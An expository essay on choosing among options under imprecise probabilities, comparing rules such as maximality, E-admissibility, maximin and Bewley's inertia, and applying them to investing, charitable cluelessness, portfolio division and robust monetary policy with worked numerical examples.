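A person who can't rank every pair of options can still rule some out. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares three ways to do this:

- *Interval dominance* rules out an option if another has a lower expectation above its upper expectation.
- *Maximality*, Walley's rule, excludes an option if some other option has higher expected utility under every plausible model.
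- *E-admissibility*, which Isaac Levi defended, keeps an option only if it is the best one available under at least one plausible model.

Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option is maximal, and that every maximal option survives interval dominance. Maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are only two options.

Interval dominance is the weakest because it ignores how two options vary together. Walley describes a football fan who thinks that the home team is at least as likely to win as to draw, at least as likely to draw as to lose, and no more likely to win than not. The chance of a win is then between 1/3 and 1/2, and the chance of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance can't rank a bet that pays 1 on a win against one that pays 1 on a draw. But a win is at least as likely as a draw under every model the fan considers. If the bet on a win also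 paid a guaranteed 0.01, maximality would rule out the bet on a draw, but interval dominance would keep both.

The difference between maximality and E-admissibility matters more for abstention. Troffaes illustrates it with six options whose payoffs depend on a coin toss with a chance of heads between 0.28 and 0.70.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected payoff | Survives interval dominance | Maximal | E-admissible |
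|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | no | no | no |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | yes | no | no |

Option 5 is the safe one, paying 2.35 for certain, and maximin selects it. It is also maximal, because no single alternative is better at every plausible chance of heads. But it is never the best option, because whatever the chance of heads, at least one of options 1, 2 and 3 has an expected payoff of 2.40 or more. A person who picks option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 otherwise gets an expected 2.40 on both heads and tails, which is more than option 5 pays. Troffaes therefore suggests that option 5 should perhaps not count as optimal. If randomizing is impossible, the objection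 seems weaker, since no option on the list is sure to do better.

In the running example at a price of 2, the investor can buy one unit, short one or hold nothing, and all three options are maximal. Holding nothing is also E-admissible, but only because an even chance of H is plausible and all three options then tie. If the investor considered just the two forecasts, 0.4 and 0.7, shorting would be best under the first and buying under the second. Holding nothing would then no longer be E-admissible, although maximin would still require it.

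Whether E-admissibility permits abstention therefore depends on including the probabilities between the forecasts, although including them never affects what maximin recommends. Levi insisted on including them all. Bradley disagrees, and gives the example of a coin that someone knows to be strongly biased without knowing which way. Including the probabilities in between would allow for the coin being fair, which the person has ruled out.

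### An investor who already owns the security

Suppose an investor owns one unit of the security and someone offers 2 for it. Keeping it is worth between 1.8 and 2.4, depending on the model. A maximin investor sells, since 2 is more than the worst case of 1.8. Bewley's investor would sell only if selling were better under every model, and keeps the unit because it is worth 2.4 if the chance of H is 0.7.

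The two investors compare the options differently. Let ω be the status quo and x the alternative. Bewley's investor switches only if

min over P in C of { E_P[u(x)] − E_P[u(ω)] } > 0.

The maximin investor calculates the minimum expected utilities of x and ω separately, so the worst model for x can differ from the worst model for ω. If ω is a sure amount of money, its expected utility is the same under every model and the two tests give the same result, so both investors stay out over the same range of prices when they start with cash. The tests give different results for the owner, because the smallest difference between selling and keeping is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, while the difference between the two minimums is 2 − 1.8 = +0.2.

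| Rule | Staying out at 2, starting with cash | Keeping the unit at an offer of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | required | ruled out |
| Interval dominance | permitted | permitted |
| Maximality | permitted | permitted |
| E-admissibility | permitted if an even chance of H is plausible | permitted |
| Bewley's rule with inertia | chosen by default | chosen by default |

An owner who follows Bewley's rule sells only above 2.4, but would have paid at most 1.8 to buy the same unit. A maximin investor has no such gap and sells a unit they own at any price above 1.8. If each investor is instead short one unit and the price is 2, the maximin investor buys it back, because staying short could cost an expected 2.4, while Bewley's investor stays short. In each case, the maximin investor moves to a position with a known expected payoff, and Bewley's investor keeps their current position.

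Some evidence suggests that people behave like Bewley's investor. Ortoleva describes a 2006 experiment by Roca and colleagues, who gave people one of the bets in an Ellsberg-type problem and then offered to exchange it. People tended to keep the bet they had, even when it was ambiguous and the alternative was not. This is hard to explain with maximin. It could be due to inertia, or to a general dislike of giving things up, which people also show when there is no ambiguity.

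### Dependence on the starting point

The main objection to inertia is that it makes investors' choices depend on what they happen to hold already. Suppose two investors have the same plausible set, but one has 2 in cash and the other owns a unit of the security. At a price of 2, each could trade into the other's position, but neither does. If a clerical error had swapped their holdings, each would have kept what the other has now.

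The status quo can affect the choice between two other options, even when the person would never choose to keep it. One version of Ortoleva's model uses a single probability to compare options when there is no status quo. Suppose it puts the chance of H at 0.55, and the person can have 2 in cash, 2.05 in cash or the security. With no status quo, they choose the security, which has an expected payoff of 2.1. But if the 2 in cash is their status quo, they rule out the security because its expected payoff might be only 1.8, and they take the 2.05 instead.

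Under inertia, a person never keeps an option when they can identify a better one, and neither of the two investors can identify a switch that is an improvement under every model. This only shows that staying put is permissible. Tossing a coin between the two positions would be equally permissible, so permissibility alone gives no reason to let the starting point decide.

Ortoleva offers a psychological reason. The default is the obvious choice when comparisons are difficult, and people worry less about making a mistake with something familiar. This helps explain inertia but does little to justify it. If familiarity means that the owner knows more about the security, that knowledge should narrow the range of plausible probabilities. Otherwise, it is hard to see why familiarity should be a reason to keep the security.

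The status quo may also carry information. Gilboa and Wang (2017) observe that some decisions "just happen", as when someone goes to work without considering whether to quit. Their decision-maker has several theories, including one that the current choice is best, and keeps that choice until another theory fits past cases better. This is a good reason to keep a choice with a track record, but not a default that is new or was assigned by mistake.

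A person who can't rank their options and doesn't want the choice to depend on the starting point needs another way to choose, and Hill describes two. One is to rely only on beliefs the person holds with enough confidence given what is at stake, as a government does when it bases climate policy only on firmly established science. The other is to use every belief, however tentative, as an entrepreneur does when following a hunch.

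Hill also argues that the stakes should affect whether a person has a preference at all. In one example, fifteen balls are drawn from an urn with replacement, and nine are black. A bet gains $15 on black and loses $10 on white, so it is favourable if the chance of black is above 0.4. The draws are just enough to reject a chance of 0.4 at the 10% level. Hill finds it reasonable to take this bet but have no preference about one that gains $1.5 million on black and loses $1 million on white. Under Bewley's rule with linear utility, this combination is impossible, because multiplying every payoff by 100,000 does not change which models favour the bet. Someone who shares Hill's judgement has to widen the plausible set as the stakes rise, and will then decline some large bets that they would accept at smaller stakes.

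## When doing nothing is also uncertain

The investor who declines an even-money bet on H at a price of 2 has the same wealth in both states. Suppose instead that the investor's income is 2 in state L and 0 in state H, with utility again linear in money. If p is the chance of H, expected income is 2(1 − p), which is 1.2 when p is 0.4 and 0.6 when p is 0.7. A unit of the security gains 1 in H and loses 1 in L, so buying one unit gives an income of 1 in both states. This raises the lowest expected income from 0.6 to 1, so a maximin investor now takes the bet.

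| Units bought at 2 | Income in H | Income in L | Lowest expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The kink in the position's value is now at one unit instead of zero, so this investor buys exactly one unit at any price between 1.8 and 2.4, where someone with certain wealth would buy none. At 2.3, buying one unit guarantees an income of 0.7, even though the purchase has a positive expected gain only if the chance of H is above 0.65. Someone who saw the purchase but not the income might wrongly conclude that the investor was confident in H.

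Maximin therefore favours positions with the same expected outcome under every plausible model, and holding nothing is such a position only for someone with no prior exposure. Under multiplier preferences the choice shifts in the same way, and the investor who bought 0.1 units with certain wealth buys 1.1 with this income. Bewley's investor behaves differently because they consider only the change a purchase would make. That change still ranges from −0.2 to +0.4, so under the inertia assumption they buy nothing and keep the exposed income.

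### When there is no cash to hold

An investor can hold nothing only if there is some safe place to keep their wealth. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011), in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, study an investor who must divide all their wealth among N assets with uncertain returns. The plausible set contains every model within a Wasserstein distance κ of a reference model. For many common measures of risk, they prove that

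worst-case risk = risk under the reference model + C · κ · ‖w‖,

where C depends on the risk measure and ‖w‖ is a measure of the size of the portfolio weights. In one version, ‖w‖ is simply the largest weight. As doubt grows, the last term outweighs the first, and among weights that add up to 1 it is smallest when they are all equal. The investor therefore ends up dividing their wealth equally.

To see why, suppose asset A has an expected return of 6% and asset B has 4%. An imaginary opponent can lower these returns by a total of κ percentage points, and will target the larger holding. This lowers the portfolio's expected return by κ points if everything is in A, but by only κ/2 if half is in each. The table shows the worst-case expected return when the investor can't borrow or sell short.

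| κ | All in A | Half in each | Cash, if available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | −4% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | −6% | −1% | 0% |

Without cash, the investor divides wealth equally between the two assets whenever κ is above 2. With cash that the opponent can't affect, the investor holds only cash once κ exceeds 10. Carassus and Wiesel (2023) find the same pattern in *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximization*. They prove that the best strategy under very high ambiguity approaches the smallest one available, which is zero if the investor may hold nothing and equal division if the weights must add up to 1.

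Pflug and colleagues tested the result on weekly returns from 2007 to 2010 for seven indices covering shares, property, gold and US Treasury bonds. When they measured risk by the average loss in the worst cases, equal weights became optimal at a radius of 0.026, well below the 0.0734 at which their proof guarantees it. With a measure based on the mean and standard deviation, the weights approached equality quickly but never seemed to reach it. Equal weights put a seventh of the portfolio in Treasuries, because the model allows as much doubt about them as about the Shanghai stock market.

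That equal treatment is the weak point, because if the investor splits one fund into two and the opponent can attack each separately, the fund's share of the portfolio rises even though the investment hasn't changed. Pflug and colleagues cite experiments by Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler in which people made a similar mistake, putting more into stocks when the menu listed more stock funds. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, point out that investors can often estimate each asset's own distribution accurately, and in that case a set that allows large shifts in every return is too wide.

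The result also needn't hold for a plausible set based on KL divergence. Such a set can only reweight outcomes that the reference model already allows, so an asset with milder possible losses keeps its advantage however large the set becomes. Pflug and colleagues offer the result as an explanation of why a rule as simple as equal division has done well against more sophisticated ones, but they don't recommend equal division in general.

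### A status quo judged by its best case

If the status quo is uncertain, a dislike of uncertainty can be a reason to leave it. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, derives people's tendency to keep the status quo from two assumptions: they dislike options whose consequences they don't know, and the status quo isn't one of those options. The second assumption fails for someone who doesn't know what will happen if they change nothing.

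Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, describe a kind of conservatism that doesn't need a certain status quo. A person gives up g for f only if

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] > max over P in D of E_P[u(g)].

The new option's worst case over a plausible set C has to beat the old option's best case over a plausible set D, which may differ from C. A larger C sets a stricter standard for the new option, like the one a doctor might set for a new treatment. A larger D makes the person more attached to an ambiguous status quo.

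When the two sets are the same, this is interval dominance used as a test for leaving the status quo. Suppose both sets contain the chances from 0.4 to 0.7. If either option is a sure amount of money, the twofold owner chooses as Bewley's investor would. Their choices differ when both options are uncertain. Suppose each owns one unit and is offered an identical unit plus 0.1 in cash in exchange. Bewley's investor accepts, since the exchange is better in every state. The twofold owner refuses, because the worst case for the new unit and cash is 1.9 and the best case for the current unit is 2.4. They would want more than 0.6 in cash to accept.

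The model also predicts that hedging the status quo makes people more willing to leave it. The owner of the security refuses 2.1 for it, because it might be worth 2.4. The owner of the opposite claim, which pays 1 in H and 3 in L, also refuses 2.1, because that claim might be worth 2.2. But someone who owns half of each is certain to get 2, so they accept 2.1. The investor with the exposed income still keeps it, because a guaranteed 1 doesn't beat a best case of 1.2.

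Echenique and colleagues describe a person who knows the range of results each option can have but can't trace how the results of two options vary together. They cite experiments on voting, auctions and matching in which people missed an option that was better whatever happened. For example, in a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is never worse than any other bid, yet people often bid something else. The model seems useful for explaining such errors, but it is poor advice for anyone who can see that the two units in the exchange pay off in the same state.

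### Inaction with large unknown consequences

Philosophers call a more extreme case *cluelessness*. If we judge actions by all their consequences, the distant ones may matter most, and we may have no idea whether they are good or bad.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) compares two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that this achieved something as good as preventing a young child's death for between $757 and $3,197. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on an experience for one seriously ill child. Judged by their direct effects, the nets are far better. But saving children may increase the population, or may reduce it because parents have fewer children when they expect them to survive. A larger population may bring more innovation or more environmental damage. Any of this could slightly change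 the risk of human extinction, and even a tiny change could outweigh all the direct benefits.

Mogensen argues that a reasonable plausible set therefore includes at least one model under which the gift to Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value. He admits he can't prove this and relies on intuition. If he is right, neither gift is better under every model, so maximality permits both. By the same reasoning, maximality also permits keeping the money, but it gives no reason to prefer doing so.

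Keeping the money also differs from declining a bet, because its consequences depend on the model as much as those of giving do. Mogensen retells a story that the priest Johann Kühberger, as a boy, saved Adolf Hitler from drowning. Any earlier decision that affected whether Kühberger was born, however trivial it seemed, also affected the rescue and what followed from it. Staying at home can be such a decision, because it too affects who meets whom.

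Treating inaction as zero can hide the uncertainty in doing nothing. Suppose that, depending on the model, giving is anywhere from 5 units worse to 10 units better than keeping the money. A donor who uses maximin and measures outcomes relative to keeping the money sees a worst case of −5 for giving and 0 for keeping, and so declines. A donor who measures relative to giving sees a worst case of −10 for keeping and 0 for giving, and so gives. They agree on every model and decide differently only because they chose different baselines. To apply maximin without a baseline, a donor would have to estimate the total value of the future under each option and each model, which is much harder than estimating the difference between the options.

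### Choosing when nothing is ruled out

One response is to estimate the long-run effects anyway and maximize expected value, which always produces an answer. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, reports that the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this the sceptical response and allows that it may be correct. Mogensen calls it naive, because a single probability hides how little we know. In the charity example, a tiny change in the estimated effect on extinction risk would reverse the answer.

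Maximin would also give an answer if a donor could somehow estimate the totals. Mogensen objects that rationality may permit maximin's pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

When there are more than two options, E-admissibility, which Mogensen calls the liberal rule, can rule out more of them than maximality. If the nets do harm under some model because they increase the population, a family-planning charity might do more good than Make-A-Wish under that model. If some charity does more good than Make-A-Wish under every model, even if the charity differs between models, E-admissibility excludes Make-A-Wish because it is never the best option. The same argument could exclude doing nothing, just as holding nothing stops being E-admissible when an investor considers only the chances 0.4 and 0.7. But the argument requires a reliable alternative for every way in which the nets might do harm.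 Mogensen doubts that these alternatives exist, since many sensible-looking projects have had no effect or made things worse.

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose setting aside the consequences we are clueless about. In their *bottom-up* version, a donor ignores each person for whom it is unclear which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. In the *top-down* version, the donor looks for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the distant future.

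The bottom-up version can recommend an option that is worse whatever happens. Suppose the chance of H is again between 0.4 and 0.7, and compared with option B, option A affects three people as follows.

| Person | Effect in H | Effect in L | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +10 | −8 | −0.8 to +4.6 |
| Ben | −8 | +10 | −2.6 to +2.8 |
| Cleo | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A bottom-up donor can't tell whether A is better than B for Ann, or whether it is better for Ben, so she ignores both and chooses B for Cleo's sake. Yet A is better overall in both states, because the effects on Ann and Ben hedge each other. A top-down donor considers all three people together and chooses A. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) nevertheless defends the bottom-up version.

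Both versions can produce cycles, in which A ranks above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural extension to sequences of choices stops a person from trading around the cycle at a loss. A commenter on the forum post *bracketing cluelessness* objects that unforeseen effects may leave us clueless even about the people who remain. A more basic objection is that bracketing gives no weight to consequences that may be enormous, even though the donor doesn't believe they are zero or cancel out.

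Others want to replace maximality's yes-or-no test with degrees. Under maximality, a preference for one option disappears if even a single model ranks the other higher, however small the margin. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that Magnus Vinding proposed letting justification come in degrees, in an essay that shared second place in a competition on cluelessness. A simple version compares the midpoints of the options' ranges, as alpha-maxmin does when α is 0.5. Giving then beats keeping the money in the example above, since the midpoint of −5 and 10 is 2.5.

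Events that neither option affects can change this ranking. Suppose A is worth 3, 0 and 0 under three models, and B is worth 1 under each. The midpoints of their ranges are 1.5 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks higher. Now add an unrelated event that happens whichever option is chosen and is worth 0, 3 and 0 under the same models. A's range is still 0 to 3, but B's is now 1 to 4, so B has the higher midpoint. A donor is also likely to be less sure of the endpoints than of the rest of the range.

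The forum post *even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity* applies the result on equal division to donations. If doing nothing is as ambiguous as each of the other options, it should receive only one share of the budget, so doubt isn't a reason to keep all the money. But the donor has to decide what counts as one option. With ten malaria charities as the only alternatives, doing nothing would get an eleventh of the budget if each charity counted separately, but half if they counted as one option.

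A donor can instead suspend judgement about the total consequences and choose for other reasons, such as a promise or a duty to people nearby. This doesn't require false precision, but the donor gives up on choosing by overall consequences, and duties can conflict.

### Reasons to treat omission as the default

None of these rules favours inaction as such, so a case for it needs another basis. The most familiar is reversibility. If we can act later but can't undo an action, waiting lets us learn more first. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) gives an example of a project that costs 145 and is worth 100 today. Its value rises or falls by 50% in each of two periods, and the investor values money received one period later at a fifth as much as money now.

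An investor who puts the chance of a rise at 1/2 waits and invests only if the value rises twice. The right to wait is worth 0.8 today, while investing now would lose 45.

Doubt about the probabilities weakens this case for waiting. Suppose the investor also considers a 1/4 chance of a rise plausible and follows maximin. After one rise, the project is worth 150, so investing immediately gains 5. Waiting for a second rise was worth 8 under the original probability but is now worth only 4, so the investor invests a period earlier. With this doubt, the right to wait is worth only 0.25 at the start.

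Waiting is the ambiguous option here, and investing ends the ambiguity. Miao and Wang cite a similar result by Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki, in which ambiguity about future offers leads job seekers to accept a job sooner. If the payoff after acting is ambiguous too, the effect can reverse. A firm that is unsure about a project's future profits may invest later, and one that is unsure what it would earn elsewhere may be slower to leave an industry. Izhakian and Yermack, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, find some evidence that ambiguity leads people to act sooner. Executives held their stock options longer when the share price was more volatile, but tended to exercise them early when ambiguity was high.

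Doing nothing also isn't always easier to reverse than acting. If the investor with the exposed income can buy the security only today, but could resell it tomorrow at about the same price, buying is easier to undo than not buying. A donor who keeps their money this year can still give it next year, but a child it would have saved may have died by then.

Inaction may also preserve options. A donor who keeps money in the bank can still give it to any charity, including one they learn about later. This matters if the donor expects to learn something useful and the good opportunities will still be there. But keeping options open sometimes requires action, such as paying a deposit to hold a house while deciding whether to buy it. A clueless donor also can't be sure that their later choices will be better, so under maximality they may not prefer waiting even when it preserves options.

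Responsibility gives a more direct reason to abstain. Many people think that we are more answerable for harm we cause than for harm we fail to prevent. On that view, it makes sense to measure the effects of giving from a baseline of not giving, and the possible loss of 5 counts for more than the possible gain of 10. But this is a moral claim about agency, and doubt about probabilities does not support it. It is also weaker for people who have accepted a duty to act, such as doctors or trustees. If it covered every remote and unforeseeable harm, it would count against almost any action, including taking a walk, which can change who meets whom. It is more plausible when limited to harms a person could reasonably foresee, but then it gives no reason to abstain because of long-run effects that nobody can predict.

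## Doing less, nothing or more in control and economic policy

A central bank that expects inflation to miss its target has to decide how far to move interest rates, often without knowing how strongly inflation will respond. In the simplest model, a policymaker observes a disturbance x and then sets an instrument r, such as an interest rate. The outcome is

y = x − k · r + u,

where k is the effect of one unit of r, and u is noise that averages zero and arrives later. The target is y = 0 and the loss is y². If x is 2 and the policymaker is sure that k is 1, the best choice is r = 2, which cancels the disturbance.

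### Brainard's answer

The economist William Brainard, as Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied a policymaker who doesn't know k but does know its mean m and its variance s². If k and u are independent, the expected loss is

(x − m · r)² + s² · r² + var(u).

Setting the slope with respect to r to zero gives

r = m · x / (m² + s²).

With x = 2 and m = 1, the response falls from 2 to 1.6 when s is 0.5, and to 1 when s is 1. Economists call this reduction *attenuation*. The policymaker accepts missing the target on average because a larger r multiplies the error in k and makes the outcome more variable.

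The response reaches zero only if m is zero, however large s becomes, for the same reason that an investor with a single probability always accepts a favourable bet if the stake is small enough.

Doubt about u doesn't change the best policy, since var(u) is the same whatever the policymaker does. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, trace this result to Henri Theil, who showed in 1957 that a policymaker unsure only of the economic outlook should treat the best forecast as certain. Attenuation is therefore a response to doubt about the instrument's effect, not a general rule for uncertain times, although central bankers have often cited it as one. Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, defended a cautious decision in 2019 by saying that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps".

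Dupraz and colleagues note that Brainard's own article includes cases where even doubt about the instrument justifies a larger response. This can happen if k and u are correlated. With covariance c between them, the best response becomes (m · x + c)/(m² + s²). For x = 2, m = 1 and s = 0.5, the best response exceeds 2 when c is above 0.5. The instrument then tends to be strongest when the noise pushes y upwards, so using more of it hedges against that noise.

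### The worst-case answer

Suppose the policymaker knows only that k lies between k₁ and k₂, and chooses r to minimize the largest possible loss. Barlevy solves this version of Brainard's problem in *Policymaking under uncertainty*. The noise again does not affect the choice of r, so only the miss x − k · r matters.

If k could have either sign, the answer is r = 0. Doing nothing leaves a miss of x whatever k is. Any other response leaves the same miss if k is zero and a larger one if k has the wrong sign. In *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, Barlevy (2010) describes an opponent who can choose k after seeing the response. If the range includes zero, the opponent can always choose k = 0, so no response can guarantee an improvement. This holds for every disturbance, so the policymaker does nothing whether x is 2 or 200.

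If k is surely positive, the largest miss occurs at one end of the range. A weak instrument leaves too much of the disturbance, and a strong one overshoots. The largest miss is as small as possible when the two are equal:

x − k₁ · r = k₂ · r − x, which gives r = x / ((k₁ + k₂)/2).

The response is x divided by the midpoint of the range. If the midpoint is also the best estimate of k, the policymaker acts as if that estimate were certain.

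The table compares the two answers for x = 2 and a best estimate of 1. Brainard's policymaker treats every value in the range as equally likely.

| Range of k | Brainard's response | Largest miss | Worst-case response | Largest miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.85 | 1.08 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 to 1.9 | 1.57 | 1.84 | 2 | 1.8 |
| −0.1 to 2.1 | 1.43 | 2.14 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 to 3 | 0.86 | 2.86 | 0 | 2 |

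The worst-case response drops from 2 to 0 as soon as the range includes a negative value. Barlevy considers this one of the rule's less appealing features, because the policymaker gives up a lot for a tiny improvement in the worst case. With a range from −0.01 to 2.01, doing nothing reduces the largest miss only from 2.02 to 2. But if k is actually 1, responding with 2 hits the target exactly, while doing nothing misses it by 2.

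The size of the jump depends on treating k as a fixed number. Suppose instead that k varies around its mean with a known variance s², and that the policymaker knows only that the mean lies between m₁ and m₂, both positive. The worst-case response is then the smaller of x divided by the midpoint of that range and Brainard's response for a mean of m₁, which is m₁ · x/(m₁² + s²). With s = 0.5, the response is 0.77 when the mean lies between 0.1 and 1.9, and 0.08 when it lies between 0.01 and 1.99. The response shrinks smoothly to zero as m₁ approaches zero, much as the maximin investor's purchases shrink as the price rises towards the lower expectation.

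Barlevy also gets a smaller response without adding any variance, by letting the range extend further above the best estimate than below it. If the best estimate is 1 but k could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5, the midpoint is 1.5 and the response to a disturbance of 2 falls to 1.33, because the main danger is now that the instrument is too powerful. If the range runs from 0.1 to 1.3, the response rises to 2.86. A policymaker who estimates k from past data would need a reason to extend the range further upward, for example that large effects are harder to rule out than small ones. If the noise in the data is symmetric, the range should be roughly symmetric too, and a worst-case policymaker who knows the sign of k would not attenuate.

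Doing nothing can also be the best choice under a worst-case criterion for reasons unrelated to k. Barlevy cites an example by Narayana Kocherlakota and Christopher Phelan in which intervention can't improve on the best outcome available without it, but makes an additional, worse outcome possible.

### Where robustness calls for more

Early work on worst-case monetary policy nevertheless found that doubt should make central banks respond more strongly. Barlevy explains this with two simplified models.

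In one model, adapted from work by Thomas Sargent, the policymaker knows what the instrument r does but not how long disturbances last. Each period's disturbance is ρ times the previous one plus a new shock. The policymaker must set r before seeing the current disturbance, so they set it to a fixed multiple a of the previous one. If they knew ρ, they would choose a = ρ.

Suppose that ρ lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Choosing the midpoint, 0.6, gives an error in ρ of 0.2 at either end, but the error is more costly at 0.8, because persistent disturbances grow larger before they die out. The average loss is proportional to

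1 + (ρ − a)²/(1 − ρ²).

With a = 0.6, the added loss is 0.11 if ρ is 0.8 and 0.05 if it is 0.4. Raising a to about 0.64 makes both losses about 0.07, so a policymaker who minimizes the worst-case added loss responds more strongly than one who is sure that ρ is 0.6.

The result comes from the larger losses that persistent disturbances cause, as Barlevy points out, and not from pessimism. Those losses also affect a policymaker who minimizes the expected loss. One who gives 0.4 and 0.8 equal probability chooses a = 0.68, which is an even stronger response.

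The other model, based on work by Marc Giannoni, has two targets, inflation π and the output gap y. The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. The targets satisfy π = λ · y + x, and the loss is π² + y² if both matter equally. The policymaker chooses π without knowing λ. A low λ is always worse, because reducing inflation then requires a larger fall in output.

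Suppose that x is 2, the best estimate of λ is 1, and λ could be as low as 0.5. A policymaker who trusts the estimate aims for inflation of 1 and expects an output gap of −1, for a loss of 2. But if λ is 0.5, the gap is −2 and the loss is 5. A policymaker who minimizes the worst-case loss allows inflation of 1.6, for a loss of 3.2 if λ is 0.5 and 2.72 if the estimate is right. This policy protects output more and fights inflation less, so whether we call it stronger depends on which target we look at.

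Worst-case reasoning favours whichever option avoids the most dangerous exposure, whether that means acting or not. The danger comes from using the instrument when the sign of k is unknown, but it may come from leaving errors alone when they build up on their own. Barlevy introduces the worst-case approach with Richard Bellman's 1956 puzzle about a hiker who wakes up in a forest one mile from a straight road and doesn't know which way it lies. A hiker who stays put never reaches the road. The worst-case solution is a precise route that reaches it within 6.40 miles whatever its direction.

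Doubt can call for a stronger response when an error grows if left alone. Suppose an error z becomes 1.2z in the next period if the policymaker does nothing, and 1.2z − k · r if the policymaker makes a response of size r. The best estimate of k is 1, but it could be as low as 0.1.

| Response | Next error if k is 1 | Next error if k is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20z | 1.20z |
| 1.20z | 0 | 1.08z |
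| 2.18z | −0.98z | 0.98z |

A response of 1.20z removes the error at once if the best estimate (k = 1) is right, but the error grows by 8% a period if the instrument is weak. The worst-case policymaker chooses 2.18z, which makes the error shrink in both cases. But if k is 1, this response overshoots in every period, and the error shrinks slowly instead of disappearing at once.

### Interest-rate rules for the United States

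Something similar happens in a model estimated from US data. Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, used two equations that Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson had fitted to postwar quarterly figures. In these equations, inflation depends on its own past and on the output gap, which depends in turn on its own past and on the real interest rate, the interest rate minus inflation. They then looked for rules of the form

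interest rate = g₁ · inflation + g₂ · output gap,

with all variables measured from their target or normal levels.

| Rule | g₁ | g₂ |
|---|---|---|
| John Taylor's 1993 rule | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Best rule if the model is exactly right | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Robust to errors and shocks of limited average size | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Robust to errors and shocks of limited maximum size | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Robust to time-varying errors in all the model's coefficients | 3.2 | 2.3 |
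| Robust to time-varying errors only in how inflation and output affect each other | 3.0 | 1.73 |

If inflation is two points above target and output is normal, the rule for an exactly correct model raises the interest rate by 5.4 points, and the most aggressive robust rule raises it by 12.8.

Inaction is dangerous in this model because inflation doesn't return to its target by itself. If the central bank holds the interest rate fixed while inflation rises, the real rate falls, output expands and inflation rises further. A value of g₁ below 1 therefore makes the economy unstable. Onatski and Stock suggest that robust rules tend to be aggressive because the worst case is an unstable economy in which policy has almost no effect. As with the growing error, the aggressive rule causes a lot of volatility if the original model is nearly right.

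The extreme rules are weak evidence about how a central bank should respond to doubts about its model, because they guard against both model errors and bad shocks, and bad shocks alone could produce the worst case. Onatski and Stock prefer to allow time-varying errors in all the coefficients. The resulting rule, with g₁ = 3.2, responds only about a fifth more strongly to inflation than the rule that is best if the model is assumed correct. They chose it to withstand the largest errors that any rule of this form can, and they acknowledge that this choice might be too cautious.

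Some kinds of doubt about the model don't justify a stronger response. When the model's errors are constant over time, the rules that tolerate the largest errors respond less to inflation than the rule that is best if the model is correct. Onatski and Stock also analysed a simpler model in which the policymaker doubts only how strongly output affects inflation. The rules that were best without that doubt already tolerated errors as large as any other rule could. Adding measurement errors to the data made one of the aggressive rules slightly weaker, but g₁ stayed above 4.6 even with very noisy data.

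### When people expect the central bank to be cautious

Brainard's model leaves out the public's expectations, which can undo the benefit of a smaller response. Dupraz and colleagues, at the Banque de France, call this the *cautiousness bias*. Their argument is easy to follow if we add the miss in inflation that people expect, e, to the earlier equation:

y = e + x − k · r + u.

Here r is the real interest rate, and in this example x = 2, m = 1 and s = 0.5. If nobody foresees the disturbance, e is 0. The central bank follows Brainard and sets r = 1.6, and inflation ends up 0.4 too high on average.

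Now suppose people foresee the disturbance and know how the bank will react. They expect inflation to be 0.4 too high and build this into their wages and prices. The bank then faces a total disturbance of 2.4 and raises r to 1.92, which still leaves inflation 0.48 too high. The adjustments stop when people expect inflation to be 0.5 too high, which makes the total disturbance 2.5 and leads the bank to set r at 2.

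A bank that ignored its doubt about k would also have set r = 2, but people would have expected it to hit the target, and on average it would have. The cautious bank gets higher inflation with the same real rate. Doing nothing would be worse still, because inflation would always be 2 points above what people expected, so expectations could never settle.

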